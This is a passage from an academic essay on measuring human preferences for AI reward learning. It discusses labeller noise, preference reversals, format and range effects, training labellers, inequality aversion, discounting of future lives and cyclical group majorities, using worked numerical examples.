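Suppose a labeller's chance of choosing an outcome rises by 10 percentage points when it has the higher income and by 20 when it has the longer life expectancy. If she answers 30% of questions at random, those effects shrink to 7 and 14 points, so life expectancy still counts twice as much as income. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that random answers in their own survey also weaken every effect by the same proportion, which leaves the ratios between effects unchanged.

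The Bradley–Terry model gives less protection. With random answers, the chance of choosing the better outcome becomes

P = q/2 + (1 − q) / (1 + e^(−lead))

If q is 0.30 and researchers fit the usual formula without q, they will estimate a true lead of 3 as 1.5, a reduction of half, and a true lead of 0.3 as 0.21, a reduction of about 30%. Large leads shrink proportionally more, so if the questions about health were mostly easy and those about income mostly close, the learned weight on health would be too low relative to income. Researchers could estimate q along with the weights, or make the questions about each feature similarly difficult.

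Random answers also raise the number of answers needed. Say researchers want to know what share of a population prefers plan B, to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, and opinion is close to evenly split. Without noise, about 1,070 people would be enough. With q at 0.30, every 10-point difference in true support shows up as 7 points in the survey, so the survey has to be accurate to within 2.1 points, and that takes about 2,180 people. The number required is the noise-free number divided by the test-retest correlation:

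1,070 / 0.49 ≈ 2,180

Asking each person twice would reduce this to about 1,630 people, but would require about 3,250 answers. When recruiting is cheap, asking new people is more efficient.

In this model, a labeller's answer about which of two outcomes she prefers is right 85% of the time. The majority of three answers is right 94% of the time, and the majority of five is right 97% of the time. Repeating the question works only if she doesn't remember her earlier answers. It is usually better to ask her about other pairs, because the same weights have to explain all her answers, and we also learn about other outcomes.

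In the tests of EARS, the simulated labeller's answers were about 90% predictable, compared with 85% for people's answers about the life stories. All else being equal, people would need to give about 30% more answers than the simulated labeller to reach the same precision.

### Mistakes that people repeat

Some errors stay the same each time a person answers. The labeller in the earlier example gives life expectancy twice the influence of income. If she saves effort on 30% of questions by choosing the higher income without reading further, the effect of income rises from 10 points to 22, and the effect of life expectancy falls from 20 to 14. Life expectancy then seems to matter about 0.6 times as much as income instead of twice as much. Collecting more answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

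Retests don't detect this shortcut, because she would make the same choice every time she used it. They also miss any stable effect of wording or layout, and shared misunderstandings, such as reading life expectancy in year thirty as a record of how long people lived.

Pooling answers has the same limitation, because two groups can agree closely even if everyone in them uses the same shortcut. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers containing advertisements, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves had reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.98 in its two conditions. In the life-story results, the correlation between two individuals' choices is only 0.22, but the average choices of two groups of 100 people judging the same pairs would have a correlation of about 0.97.

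A shortcut can also look like a strong preference. In the Crohn's disease study, 9.6% of patients always chose the option that was best on one attribute. Seven of them always avoided prednisone, a steroid, and five always avoided a rare risk of cancer. These patients may have skipped the other attributes, or they may have read everything and cared most about that one. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues conclude in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* that a failed check is an unexpected answer to investigate, and that extra questions about understanding may not reveal its cause.

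De Ruijter, van Exel and Mouter (2026), in *It should be relevant, reliable and feasible*, cite a review of 1,279 discrete choice experiments in which only 2% tried to understand participants' responses. To address this, they wrote 13 statements about whether the choices were clear, relevant and manageable. They tested the statements on 1,020 people in the Netherlands who had just chosen between packages of measures for a future pandemic. That task is much like judging summaries of the lockdown policies in EARS.

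### Should inconsistent people be removed?

Among the studies Tervonen and colleagues reviewed that included a question with an obvious answer, nearly half could remove people from the data for failing it. A single repeated question would be an even worse filter. Suppose 10% of labellers guess every time, and the other 90% take the task seriously but repeat their answers only 75% of the time. Removing everyone who changed their answer would exclude half of the guessers (5% of all labellers) and a quarter of the serious labellers (22.5%), so more than four in five of the people removed would have been trying to answer properly.

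Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested both kinds of check in four new surveys and found them unreliable for screening. In all but one scenario, screening worked considerably better when it used a measure of how well all of a person's answers fit the statistical model. This measure needs no extra questions, but people with unusual values may also fit badly if the model was built around typical ones.

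Removing the people who fail often makes little difference to the estimates. Ten of the studies in Tervonen and colleagues' review compared results with and without them, and none found the model sensitive to their removal. But Tervonen and colleagues warn that people who fail may differ from everyone else, for example by being less comfortable with numbers. Removing them from the data for a reward function would then leave out their values.

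## How far does the way of asking change the answer?

Repeating a question doesn't reveal errors that the question itself causes. To find these, researchers ask about the same preference in two ways and check whether the answers agree. Someone who prefers plan B to plan A should choose B when she sees both plans, and value B more highly when she sees each one alone. People's choices and valuations often disagree, and some of the disagreements are large enough to change which plan a learned reward function would favour.

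### Choosing and pricing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets. Each pair had a safe bet, with a good chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a small chance of a large one. People chose between the two and, separately, named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this pattern preference reversal.

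Preference reversals persisted under the stricter controls and stronger incentives that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott had expected to eliminate them. They wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Later experiments, including those in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), tested markets, repetition and feedback, and Collins and James (2015) credit that work with making reversals rarer. Labellers can't get the same help, because nobody can give them feedback on thirty-year outcomes they have never lived through.

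In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), Loomes and Pogrebna tested whether random answers could explain the pattern. Their second experiment had 184 participants. The safe bet was an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot was a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two bets eight times, spread over the session. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and sure amounts from £4 to £11, and the researchers used these choices to infer what each bet was worth to them. Participants also stated each bet's value by moving a slider.

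| Source of the two values | Preferred the safe bet, valued the long shot more | Preferred the long shot, valued the safe bet more |
|---|---|---|
| Choices against sure amounts | 12 people | 1 person |
| Values stated with the slider | 117 people | 1 person |

Almost two thirds of people reversed when they stated values, but reversals nearly disappeared when the same people's values came from their choices. Eighty-five people typically valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet took the safe bet all eight times.

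Asking for a sum of money may draw people's attention to the sums in the bet, so that they start from the £50 and adjust down too little. People may also be unsure what the bets are worth. Someone who is unsure could reasonably value the long shot at anything up to £50, but the safe bet at no more than £12. However, uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain the answers of those 85 people, who never wavered in their choices.

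Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the direct choices would put the safe bet ahead by about 1.4, because people took it 80% of the time. Counting each person's higher stated value as a choice would put the long shot ahead by about 1.7. More answers wouldn't bring these estimates together, since Loomes and Pogrebna found that people were quite regular within each task.

The same thing could happen with summaries if researchers asked how much income growth a longer life is worth. The answer is in units of income, so people may pay too much attention to the income row, and the learned weight on life expectancy would then be too low.

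### The most important attribute

In a matching question, the researcher leaves one number blank and asks people to fill it in so that both options are equally good. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared matching with choice. In one problem, the first of two road safety programmes would hold yearly deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the second would hold them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose took the first programme, which implies that they valued each of the 70 extra lives at more than about $610,000. Other people saw the same figures without the $55 million and filled in the missing cost. Nearly all of them wrote less than $55 million, which implies that they would have preferred the cheaper programme.

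Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. When people choose, they give more weight to the attribute they consider most important than they do when they match. People may need a reason they can defend when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is easier to defend than a particular price for a life.

In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) had the same people do both tasks. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients needed treatment. One treatment cost a million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of them. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. Someone who wrote 1.1 million was in effect paying 10 million kronor for each death avoided. Later in the survey, participants had to choose between the two treatments, with the second at the cost they had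 given.

Members of the Swedish public took the safer treatment in 92% of choices across the cancer scenario and a similar one about spinal surgery, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two treatments were really equal. International experts on setting priorities in health care, who should be used to such trade-offs, took it in 84% of choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 92% corresponds to a lead of 2.4 for the safer treatment, although the two had come out equal in matching.

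These results call for some caution, partly because Persson and colleagues left out everyone who wouldn't pay more for the safer treatment. This removed 46% of the Swedish sample in the cancer scenario and 31% in the other. They suspect that most of these people were protesting against the question. The safer treatment also had no risk at all, and eliminating a risk may be more attractive than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Finally, the experiment shows how many people moved away from their own matching answer but not how far. Persson and colleagues suggest measuring this by raising the cost until people change their minds.

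The effect also appears outside matching and choice. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favour the most important attribute when they judge how strongly they prefer one option. They do so less when they rate the options, and less still when they put a money value on each. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give this attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Nearly all the reward learning described so far uses comparisons, where people have to tell options apart.

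Psychologists disagree about what changes between tasks. Tversky and colleagues theorize that people give the same information different weights. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people rate the attractiveness of gambles and name buying prices for them, and found that the order of preference changed with the task in ways that different weights couldn't explain. They propose that people combine the information differently. If so, researchers couldn't correct for the task by adjusting the weights, because people would be using a different formula in each one.

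### One person, two exchange rates

In an invented case, a labeller first answers a matching question about outcomes E and F, which have the same life satisfaction.

| | Outcome E | Outcome F |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | +60% | ? |
| Life expectancy | +2 years | +3 years |

She fills in 50%. The extra year of life therefore makes up for 10 percentage points of income growth, and *y*, the worth of a year, is 10.

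A week later she chooses between E and several versions of F. She picks F at 50% income growth, the level she had called a tie, and also at 45% and 40%. At 35% she picks each outcome about half the time, and below that she picks E. Now *y* is 60 − 35 = 25.

Suppose a point of life satisfaction is worth 40 percentage points to her in both formats. Plan A is then better for her when 30 > 0.4 × 40 + *y*, which means when *y* is less than 14. A system that learned from her matching answer would carry out plan A, and one that learned from her choices would carry out plan B.

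Pooling the answers doesn't solve this. If the pooled estimate were a simple average of all her answers, plan A would win once about three quarters of them came from matching. The choice of plan for the country would then depend on the researcher's mix of questions.

People's choices are more consistent than their numerical answers when they are asked again later, which was the argument for using comparisons, but a consistent answer can still be too high. The purpose of the reward function doesn't settle which format to trust either. Picking one plan from a list resembles choosing, but fine-tuning a plan by giving up a little income for a little more health depends on the kind of exchange rate that people state directly in matching.

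### Quantities and ranges

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), Kahneman describes a survey that asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups read that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. On average, they said their households would pay $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Kahneman argues that people respond to a mental image of one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that this image is the same however many birds there are.

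Defenders of such surveys point out that respondents also read what share of the bird population was at stake, which was at most about 2% in all three versions. People who based their answers on that share would have had little reason to pay much more when the number of birds was larger. Defenders also cite other surveys in which people offered more money for larger benefits.

Bartels (2006) illustrates the difference between shares and numbers with an imagined television debate. An opponent of a social programme complains that it spends $1.2 billion a year to help only 4% of Americans. A supporter replies that the same programme helps 12 million people for about $9 from the average taxpayer. A table of outcomes must give deaths or jobs as shares, numbers or both, and a labeller who sees only one form may react to how large or small the figure looks.

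The effect on a fitted weight can be large. The answers about 2,000 birds imply a value of 4 cents per bird, and those about 200,000 imply 0.044 cents, about 90 times less. A reward function with a single weight per bird can't match both. If labellers treated deaths this way, a weight fitted to questions about small disasters would be far too high to predict their answers about large ones, and a weight fitted to large disasters would let a system accept small ones for too little in return. Putting both numbers in the same comparison should help, because labellers would easily notice the difference. But in pairs that set deaths against income, the number of deaths may vary mostly between questions rather than within a pair.

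People also tend to neglect a feature's range, the gap between its lowest and highest values, when rating its importance. We can't sensibly compare the importance of life expectancy and income until we know how many years and how much income are at stake. Life expectancy should get a much higher rating if the possible gain is up to ten years than if it is up to ten days. In 1993 the decision analysts Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported that people adjusted their importance ratings too little when the ranges changed.

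As an extreme case, suppose a labeller judges every figure by its place in the range and cares equally about the full range of each feature. If income growth runs from 0% to 60% and life expectancy gains from 0 to 4 years, she treats 4 years as worth 60 percentage points, so *y* is 15. If the gains run up to 10 years, *y* falls to 6. With life satisfaction still worth 40, she favours plan B when the gains run up to 4 years and plan A when they run up to 10. In EARS a language model estimates the ranges, so its estimates could determine which plan she favours, even though they aren't estimates of how much a year of life is worth.

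The other options on offer can also influence a choice. Simonson and Tversky propose that people like an option more when it offers a favourable trade-off compared with the others, and that they avoid extremes. A pair has no middle option, so avoiding extremes shouldn't matter within a single comparison. The trade-off effect could matter if labellers remember earlier pairs. Someone who has just seen several outcomes that give up 5 points of income growth for a year of life may find 15 points a lot to give up. Active learning makes this harder to control, because each person's answers determine which pairs she sees next.

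Comparisons may still be safer than ratings here. Mellers and colleagues also changed the mix of good and bad gambles that people saw, which altered the spacing of their judgments but had little effect on the order. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the order within each pair. The order may not be as stable when people judge tables about whole countries, which are more complicated and less familiar than gambles.

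### Are the preferences there to be measured?

On one reading of these experiments, the labeller has an exchange rate between income and life expectancy, and each format measures it with its own error:

measured exchange rate = true exchange rate + error of the format

The invented labeller's answers give 10 = *y* + (error of matching) and 25 = *y* + (error of choice). These two equations have three unknowns, so the reward learner needs another assumption, such as that matching has no error or that the two errors cancel out. Her answers can't confirm that assumption.

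Slovic defended the other reading in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), arguing that people often work out a preference while answering and that the format influences how they do it. If so, people may have no exchange rate before they are asked, and so none that could be measured wrongly. Choosing a format, like choosing the features, would then be part of deciding what the system should value, and researchers should have to justify the choice.

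A reward learner that accepted this could keep the range of 10 to 25 as its final answer. It could safely recommend plans that win at both ends of the range. Plans A and B swap places within the range, so the system should return that decision to people and explain that it depends on how much income they would give up for a year of life. However, a system that waits whenever formats disagree may seldom act.

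Neither reading fits all the evidence. People clearly bring some values with them. They hardly ever choose an option that is worse on every attribute, and in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments they chose the bets less often as the sure amounts rose. But few people have ever had to decide how much national income a year of life expectancy is worth, and it would be surprising if they all had a number ready. Most likely, people know which way they want each row to move, have a rough idea of what matters most, and construct the exact rates when someone asks.

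### Better questions

Decision analysts usually use swing weighting to keep people from neglecting ranges. The labeller imagines a country with the worst value in every row and picks the row she would most like to move to its best value. She gives that swing 100 points and scores the other swings relative to it. Dividing each score by its row's range gives the weight per unit.

Suppose the ranges are 60 percentage points of income growth, one point of life satisfaction and four years of life expectancy, and she gives these swings 100, 60 and 80 points. Then

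worth of a year of life = (80 / 4) / (100 / 60) = 12 percentage points

By the same calculation, a point of life satisfaction is worth 36. Plan A is better, because 0.4 × 36 + 12 = 26.4, which is less than 30. If the range of life expectancy were ten years instead of four, she should give that range twice as many points as income.

Gregory Fischer's experiments in the 1990s suggest that people adjust their weights to the ranges better when the question states those ranges explicitly. Swing weighting does this, but it asks for numbers, which people repeat less reliably than choices, and it doesn't stop people from exaggerating the importance of the row they care about most. Researchers could instead print the range next to each row of an ordinary comparison. They could test this by showing different ranges to two groups of labellers. If the learned value of a year of life changed with the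 range, people would still be judging each outcome by its position within the range.

Asking in several formats reveals a disagreement but doesn't show which answer is right. In Persson and colleagues' survey, comparing people's choices with their matching answers would have flagged nearly everyone. Inferring values from choices also takes more questions than asking for them directly. In Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment, estimating what one bet was worth to one person took 36 choices, and a reward function for a country requires estimating several exchange rates.

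Researchers could also show people their contradictions and let them revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), first asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many people changed the choices to fit the rule. If the invented labeller saw that she had called F with 50% income growth a tie but still chose it at 40%, she might settle on 42%. Her value for a year would then be 18, and plan B would win. This revised value is more likely to reflect her considered view than the 10 or the 25. But it could depend on which answer the screen invited her to change, so researchers should vary that at random.

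A survey can replace the table with life stories, as Abdel Haq and colleagues' does. Readers then don't have to interpret percentage points, and no column makes one number look like the obvious reason for a choice. But the writer decides how vivid each fact is, and readers can miss the less vivid ones, so stories have format effects of their own. They are most useful as a second format to compare with a table, especially if both describe the same outcomes.

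### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers to fit a preference model, whereas most researchers who find a gap between the two change the model. They used a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' earlier study and taught participants its rules and points, so the participants knew the true reward. They then tried to make people compare clips by partial return (the points collected during the clip) or by regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible).

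In the first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret, but weren't told to use it. Researchers couldn't do this in practice, because calculating either score requires the reward function they want to learn. The experiment instead tests how easily people can be influenced. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two scores and practised with feedback. In the third, only the question changed. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

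The researchers repeated the training experiment, using a new game after the lesson. In this game, a spaceship had to reach the Earth. They also repeated the question experiment in a game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. Because luck affects the outcome in that game, they added a third target, the change in expected return, which measures how much the vehicle's prospects improved during a clip, including any effect of luck.

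| What changed | Intended basis for answers | People influenced | Answers moved as intended | Learned reward worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Score on the screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
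| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with luck | Change in expected return | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with luck | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

A learned reward counted as better if it led to near-optimal driving more often than a reward learned from an uninfluenced group's preferences. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

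Showing people the score and training them in the same game each had a clear effect on their answers (p < 0.01 in each case). Changing the question had a small effect, significant only for partial return (p < 0.05). Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared individual answers. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the results may be less certain than the p-values indicate.

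The failures are at least as informative for anyone designing questions about outcomes. People who learned to calculate regret didn't apply the skill in the spaceship game, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the lesson and the new game together exhausted them. There was also less room to improve, because untrained people's answers already matched regret more closely than trained people's answers matched partial return. In the game with luck, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move answers towards the change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. Training people on partial return in the same game changed their answers as planned but produced a worse reward function. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, which can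 leave the true reward undetermined even when people's answers follow it.

Asking people to compare summaries of whole outcomes avoids much of the choice between partial return and regret, but the wording of the question matters just as much. "Which country would you rather live in?" encourages people to think of themselves, "Which outcome is better for its people?" asks for an impartial judgment, and "Which plan would you vote for?" brings expectations and party loyalties back into the answer. In Benjamin and Heffetz's survey, life satisfaction counted for much less in votes on policy than in personal choices.

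### Measuring or shaping

One objection is that such training teaches people what to answer, and researchers then treat those answers as their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. This is plausible in their experiments, because the values were points in a game that everyone had just learned. But there is no agreed value for a year of life, so researchers asking about that couldn't tell whether training had changed only people's answers or also the values behind them.

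The objection would be decisive if there were a neutral way of asking, but none of the evidence suggests there is one. People give more weight to the most important attribute when they make a plain choice, and more weight to money when they are asked for a price. The ranges in the table affect their answers even if nobody mentions them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgments because they believed their answers would train a system and wanted to teach it better norms. Labellers who are left alone are therefore still subject to influences that nobody has chosen.

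Some influences are easier to defend than others. Explaining what life expectancy measures helps a labeller answer the question she was asked, and reminding her to read every row is also reasonable. Teaching her to add up the rows with fixed weights is harder to defend. She may believe that no amount of income can make up for a famine, and the training would remove that belief from the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers might want people to follow a particular model because it makes learning easier, even if a more accurate model of their preferences were available. That is a sound reason in a delivery game, but not when people are judging a country's future, because the algorithm is supposed to adapt to what they want.

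Researchers could test whether training makes labellers' answers fit the model at the expense of their values. They would train one group of labellers, leave another untrained, and learn a reward function from each group's answers. Both groups would then see the plans that each reward function recommends, without knowing which function a plan came from, and say which plans they could accept. Training would have had this effect if trained labellers rejected the plans learned from their own answers more often than untrained labellers rejected theirs.

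## Do people have usable preferences over the future of a whole society?

Abdel Haq and colleagues' respondents could judge a life story by imagining themselves in it. A labeller who compares two futures of a country can't do that, because each future contains millions of people whose lives go differently. She has to decide whether a gain for many makes up for a loss to a few, and how much to care about people who aren't born yet. The plan may also change how many people are born. The quantities are unfamiliar too, because nobody knows what it's like for a whole country's average life satisfaction to rise by 0.4 points, even if she knows how a pay rise feels.

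### Risk for oneself and inequality among others

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the UK to choose between sure outcomes and gambles. They recruited participants online, with quotas for age, sex and party support, and analysed 297 responses. The outcomes were five imaginary lives that differed in work, relationships and physical fitness. Participants typically rated these lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for life satisfaction. In some gambles the worse outcome was death.

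In the personal choices, which had a medical setting, participants chose between one of these lives for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one. In the choices about society, they acted as a policymaker. One policy gave everybody the same life, while the other gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. Participants read that the policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would gain or lose. The philosopher John Rawls made this kind of choice famous as choosing behind a "veil of ignorance." If 10% of people will be worse off, each person behind the veil has a 10% chance of being one of them. Someone who thought only of her own prospects would therefore accept the same odds in both kinds of choice.

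Each gamble began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. If a participant refused, the chance fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to one in a million. Let *p* be the chance of the worse outcome at which she finds the gamble and the sure life equally good. Then

U(sure life) = p × U(worse life) + (1 − p) × U(better life)

where U is utility, the value she places on a life. Rearranging this gives

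(utility lost if the gamble fails) / (utility gained if it succeeds) = (1 − p) / p

Someone who refuses at 1 in 5 and accepts at 1 in 10 has a *p* between the two. Cooper and colleagues take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.14, which gives a ratio of 6.1. They link gambles on neighbouring lives to draw a utility curve for each person. When the lives are evenly spaced, a ratio above 1 makes the curve concave, so an extra point matters less to people who are already satisfied.

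Excluding the gambles with death, 79% of people were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. The median ratio was 2.2 for personal choices and 4.0 for choices about society. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, though the heading in their results table suggests this figure includes ties. People who were cautious for themselves also tended to be cautious for others (correlation 0.62).

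Aversion to inequality had almost no correlation with a scale of left- and right-wing attitudes (−0.05), and it didn't differ significantly between the parties' voters. This is surprising because left and right have long argued about redistributing income. Cooper and colleagues suggest that asking about life satisfaction avoids the familiar arguments about money. The comparison included about 270 people, which was probably enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, so any link is likely to be weak.

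The gap between the two ratios is less certain than the aversion. Participants always made the personal choices first, and a medical decision differs from a policy decision in more ways than the number of people affected. The odds also started at 1 in 2 and only went down, so the procedure could distinguish many levels of caution but recorded all bold choices the same way.

### Why the average can rank societies wrongly

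A reward function that is linear in average life satisfaction values every point equally, whoever gets it. Suppose instead that each two-point step up the scale is worth a quarter as much as the step below it, in line with the median ratio for society. If the step from 8 to 10 is worth 1 unit, the steps below it are worth 4, 16 and 64. If a life at 2 has a utility of 0, a life at 6 has 80 and a life at 8 has 84.

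| | Everyone at 6 | Four fifths at 8, one fifth at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Average utility with a ratio of 4 | 80 | 67 |
| Average utility with a ratio of 2.2 | 15.5 | 14.2 |

The unequal society scores higher under the linear reward for any positive weight on the average, but the equal one scores higher under the utility curve, even with the milder ratio that people applied to their own lives. With a ratio of 4, the unequal society would be better only if fewer than 5% of its people were at 2.

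The same problem could affect plans A and B. Plan B raises average life satisfaction by 0.6 points, but this could mean four fifths of people rise from 8 to 9 while the rest fall from 4 to 3. If we join the points of the curve for a ratio of 4 with straight lines, the loss to the minority is 16 times the gain to everyone else.

Cooper and colleagues applied their curves to official British data, in which average life satisfaction was 7.45, to estimate what level would be as good as the real distribution if everyone had it. They got 6.80 to 6.99 from the personal choices and 5.69 to 6.53 from the choices about society. These gaps of 0.46 to 1.76 points below the average may be too large, because people tend to give tiny probabilities too much weight, which makes them look more cautious than they are. When the researchers corrected for this with typical figures from an earlier experiment, the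 gaps shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. That experiment didn't test chances below 1 in 100, so the size of the correction is itself a guess, though its direction seems fairly safe.

A simple fix is to replace the average with the share of people in each of several bands, such as 0–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10, and learn a weight for each share. The reward is still a weighted sum, and labellers can see how many people are doing badly, though the summary needs several rows instead of one. Average utility would need only one row, but few labellers could make sense of it, and the designers would have to choose the utility curve first.

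### Lives now and lives later

Distribution over time raises the further problem of discounting, which means counting a future benefit as less than the same benefit today. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) measured discounting in telephone surveys of American households. In one question, respondents chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. According to *Discounting Human Lives*, an article on the research in the magazine *Resources*, 68% chose to save the 100 lives now.

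The researchers varied the numbers and estimated how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today. The discount rate in the table is the constant yearly rate that gives this number in the formula lives = e^(rate × years).

| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
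| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

A designer's evaluation of a thirty-year plan would depend heavily on which of these rates they used. One life today is worth about 154 lives in year thirty at 16.8%, but about three at 3.8%.

The falling rate also means that the best plan can change over time. People today value 11 lives in year 50 the same as 44 in year 100, or one life the same as four. They would therefore favor a policy that loses one life in year 50 to save five in year 100. But when year 50 arrives, people with the same preferences would want 11 lives saved in year 100 for the one lost immediately, so they would cancel the policy. A system would have to either keep today's weights and override the people of year 50, or keep updating its weights and abandon its own plans.

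Part of the discount seems to reflect what people expect rather than what they prefer. In a survey around Washington, D.C., Cropper and colleagues asked people who had always chosen to save lives now why they had done so. About 31% said technology would provide ways to save people later, and 15% said the future was uncertain. These people may value future lives as much as present ones but doubt that the programme will be needed or will work. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which is closer to a real preference for the present. At the other extreme, about 10% of respondents across the surveys chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

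Asking the question differently can make the discount disappear. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes an American study by Shane Frederick in which people chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations. 80% preferred equal shares. Frederick tried several formats on 401 people, and many showed no preference for the current generation. People also discounted less when they filled in a number than when they chose between programmes. He suspected that offering different numbers of lives at different times suggests to people that they ought to discount.

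Graham and colleagues asked British adults to choose among three health policies that would each save six million lives. A later version of the question replaced the equal-shares option because some people may choose it without much thought.

| Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generation (millions) | With an equal option | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% |
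| 2, 2, 2 | 54% | not offered |
| 1, 2, 3 | not offered | 51% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% |

Anyone who discounted future lives at all should have chosen the policy that saved three million lives in their own generation, but fewer than a quarter did. For flood protection, about 30% chose the equivalent policy. However, the most popular policy in each version also ranked in the middle for how much it helped the respondent's own generation. Support for the middle option hardly changed when a policy that favoured grandchildren replaced equal shares, so some people may have been avoiding the extremes. Because every policy saved the same total number of lives, the answers don't show how many future lives people would give up to save one today.

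Wording may explain much of the gap between these surveys' results. "Your children's generation" makes people think of family, while "25 years from now" makes them think of strangers and an uncertain forecast. A better question for reward learning would state that the future lives are certain to be at stake and that no later invention could save them. If people still valued future lives less, designers would have to decide whether to respect that preference. Graham and colleagues cite the Stern report on the economics of climate change, which argued for treating the welfare of future generations "on a par with our own", but Cropper and colleagues found it comforting that the public appeared to agree with discounting.

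People also care whose lives are saved. In Cropper and colleagues' survey, the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old about as good as saving seven 60-year-olds, though the difference in remaining years would justify a ratio of only about three. The ratio for a 40-year-old was also about seven. A row for life expectancy can't represent these preferences, because it counts a year the same at every age.

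### How many people there should be

A thirty-year plan can change the size of the population, for example through housing costs or migration policy. Suppose one plan leads to 10 million people with an average life satisfaction of 7.0, and another to 12 million with an average of 6.5. Judged by the average, the smaller population is better. Judged by the total, the larger one may be, depending on how satisfied someone must be before her existence counts as an improvement. If that level is *c*, then

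total = number of people × (average life satisfaction − c)

With *c* at 2, the smaller population's total is 50 million and the larger one's is 54 million, so the larger population ranks higher. With *c* at 5, the totals are 20 million and 18 million, and the smaller population ranks higher. We can't learn *c* from comparisons between populations of equal size, because it cancels out. The summaries of plans A and B don't mention population.

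Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population Ethical Intuitions*, found that people care about both average and total happiness. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. But they also judged that adding suffering people to an even more miserable world was an improvement, because it raised the average. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total. A reward based only on the average would build in the more troubling judgment. It would increase if a million people with a well-being of 3 were added to a country where everyone else was at 2.

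### When groups disagree

The examples so far have mostly used one labeller or a median respondent, but a country has only one future, and people disagree about what it should be. Even with life stories, an estimated 20% of people prefer the less popular life in a typical pair. With three or more options, disagreement can leave the public with no consistent ranking. In an invented example, three groups consider three futures for their country: Rich, Healthy and Equal.

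| What the group cares about most | Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40% | Rich, Healthy, Equal |
| Life expectancy | 35% | Healthy, Equal, Rich |
| Equality | 25% | Equal, Rich, Healthy |

Each group's preferences are consistent, but 65% prefer Rich to Healthy, 75% prefer Healthy to Equal, and 60% prefer Equal to Rich. So whichever future the government picks, a majority would prefer one of the others.

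A reward function can't represent a cycle in a group's preferences any more than it can in one person's. If researchers ask about every pair equally often and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers, Healthy gets a reward of about 0.13, Rich 0.07 and Equal −0.20. The system would choose Healthy because the model predicts that 52% of people prefer it to Rich, when only 35% do.

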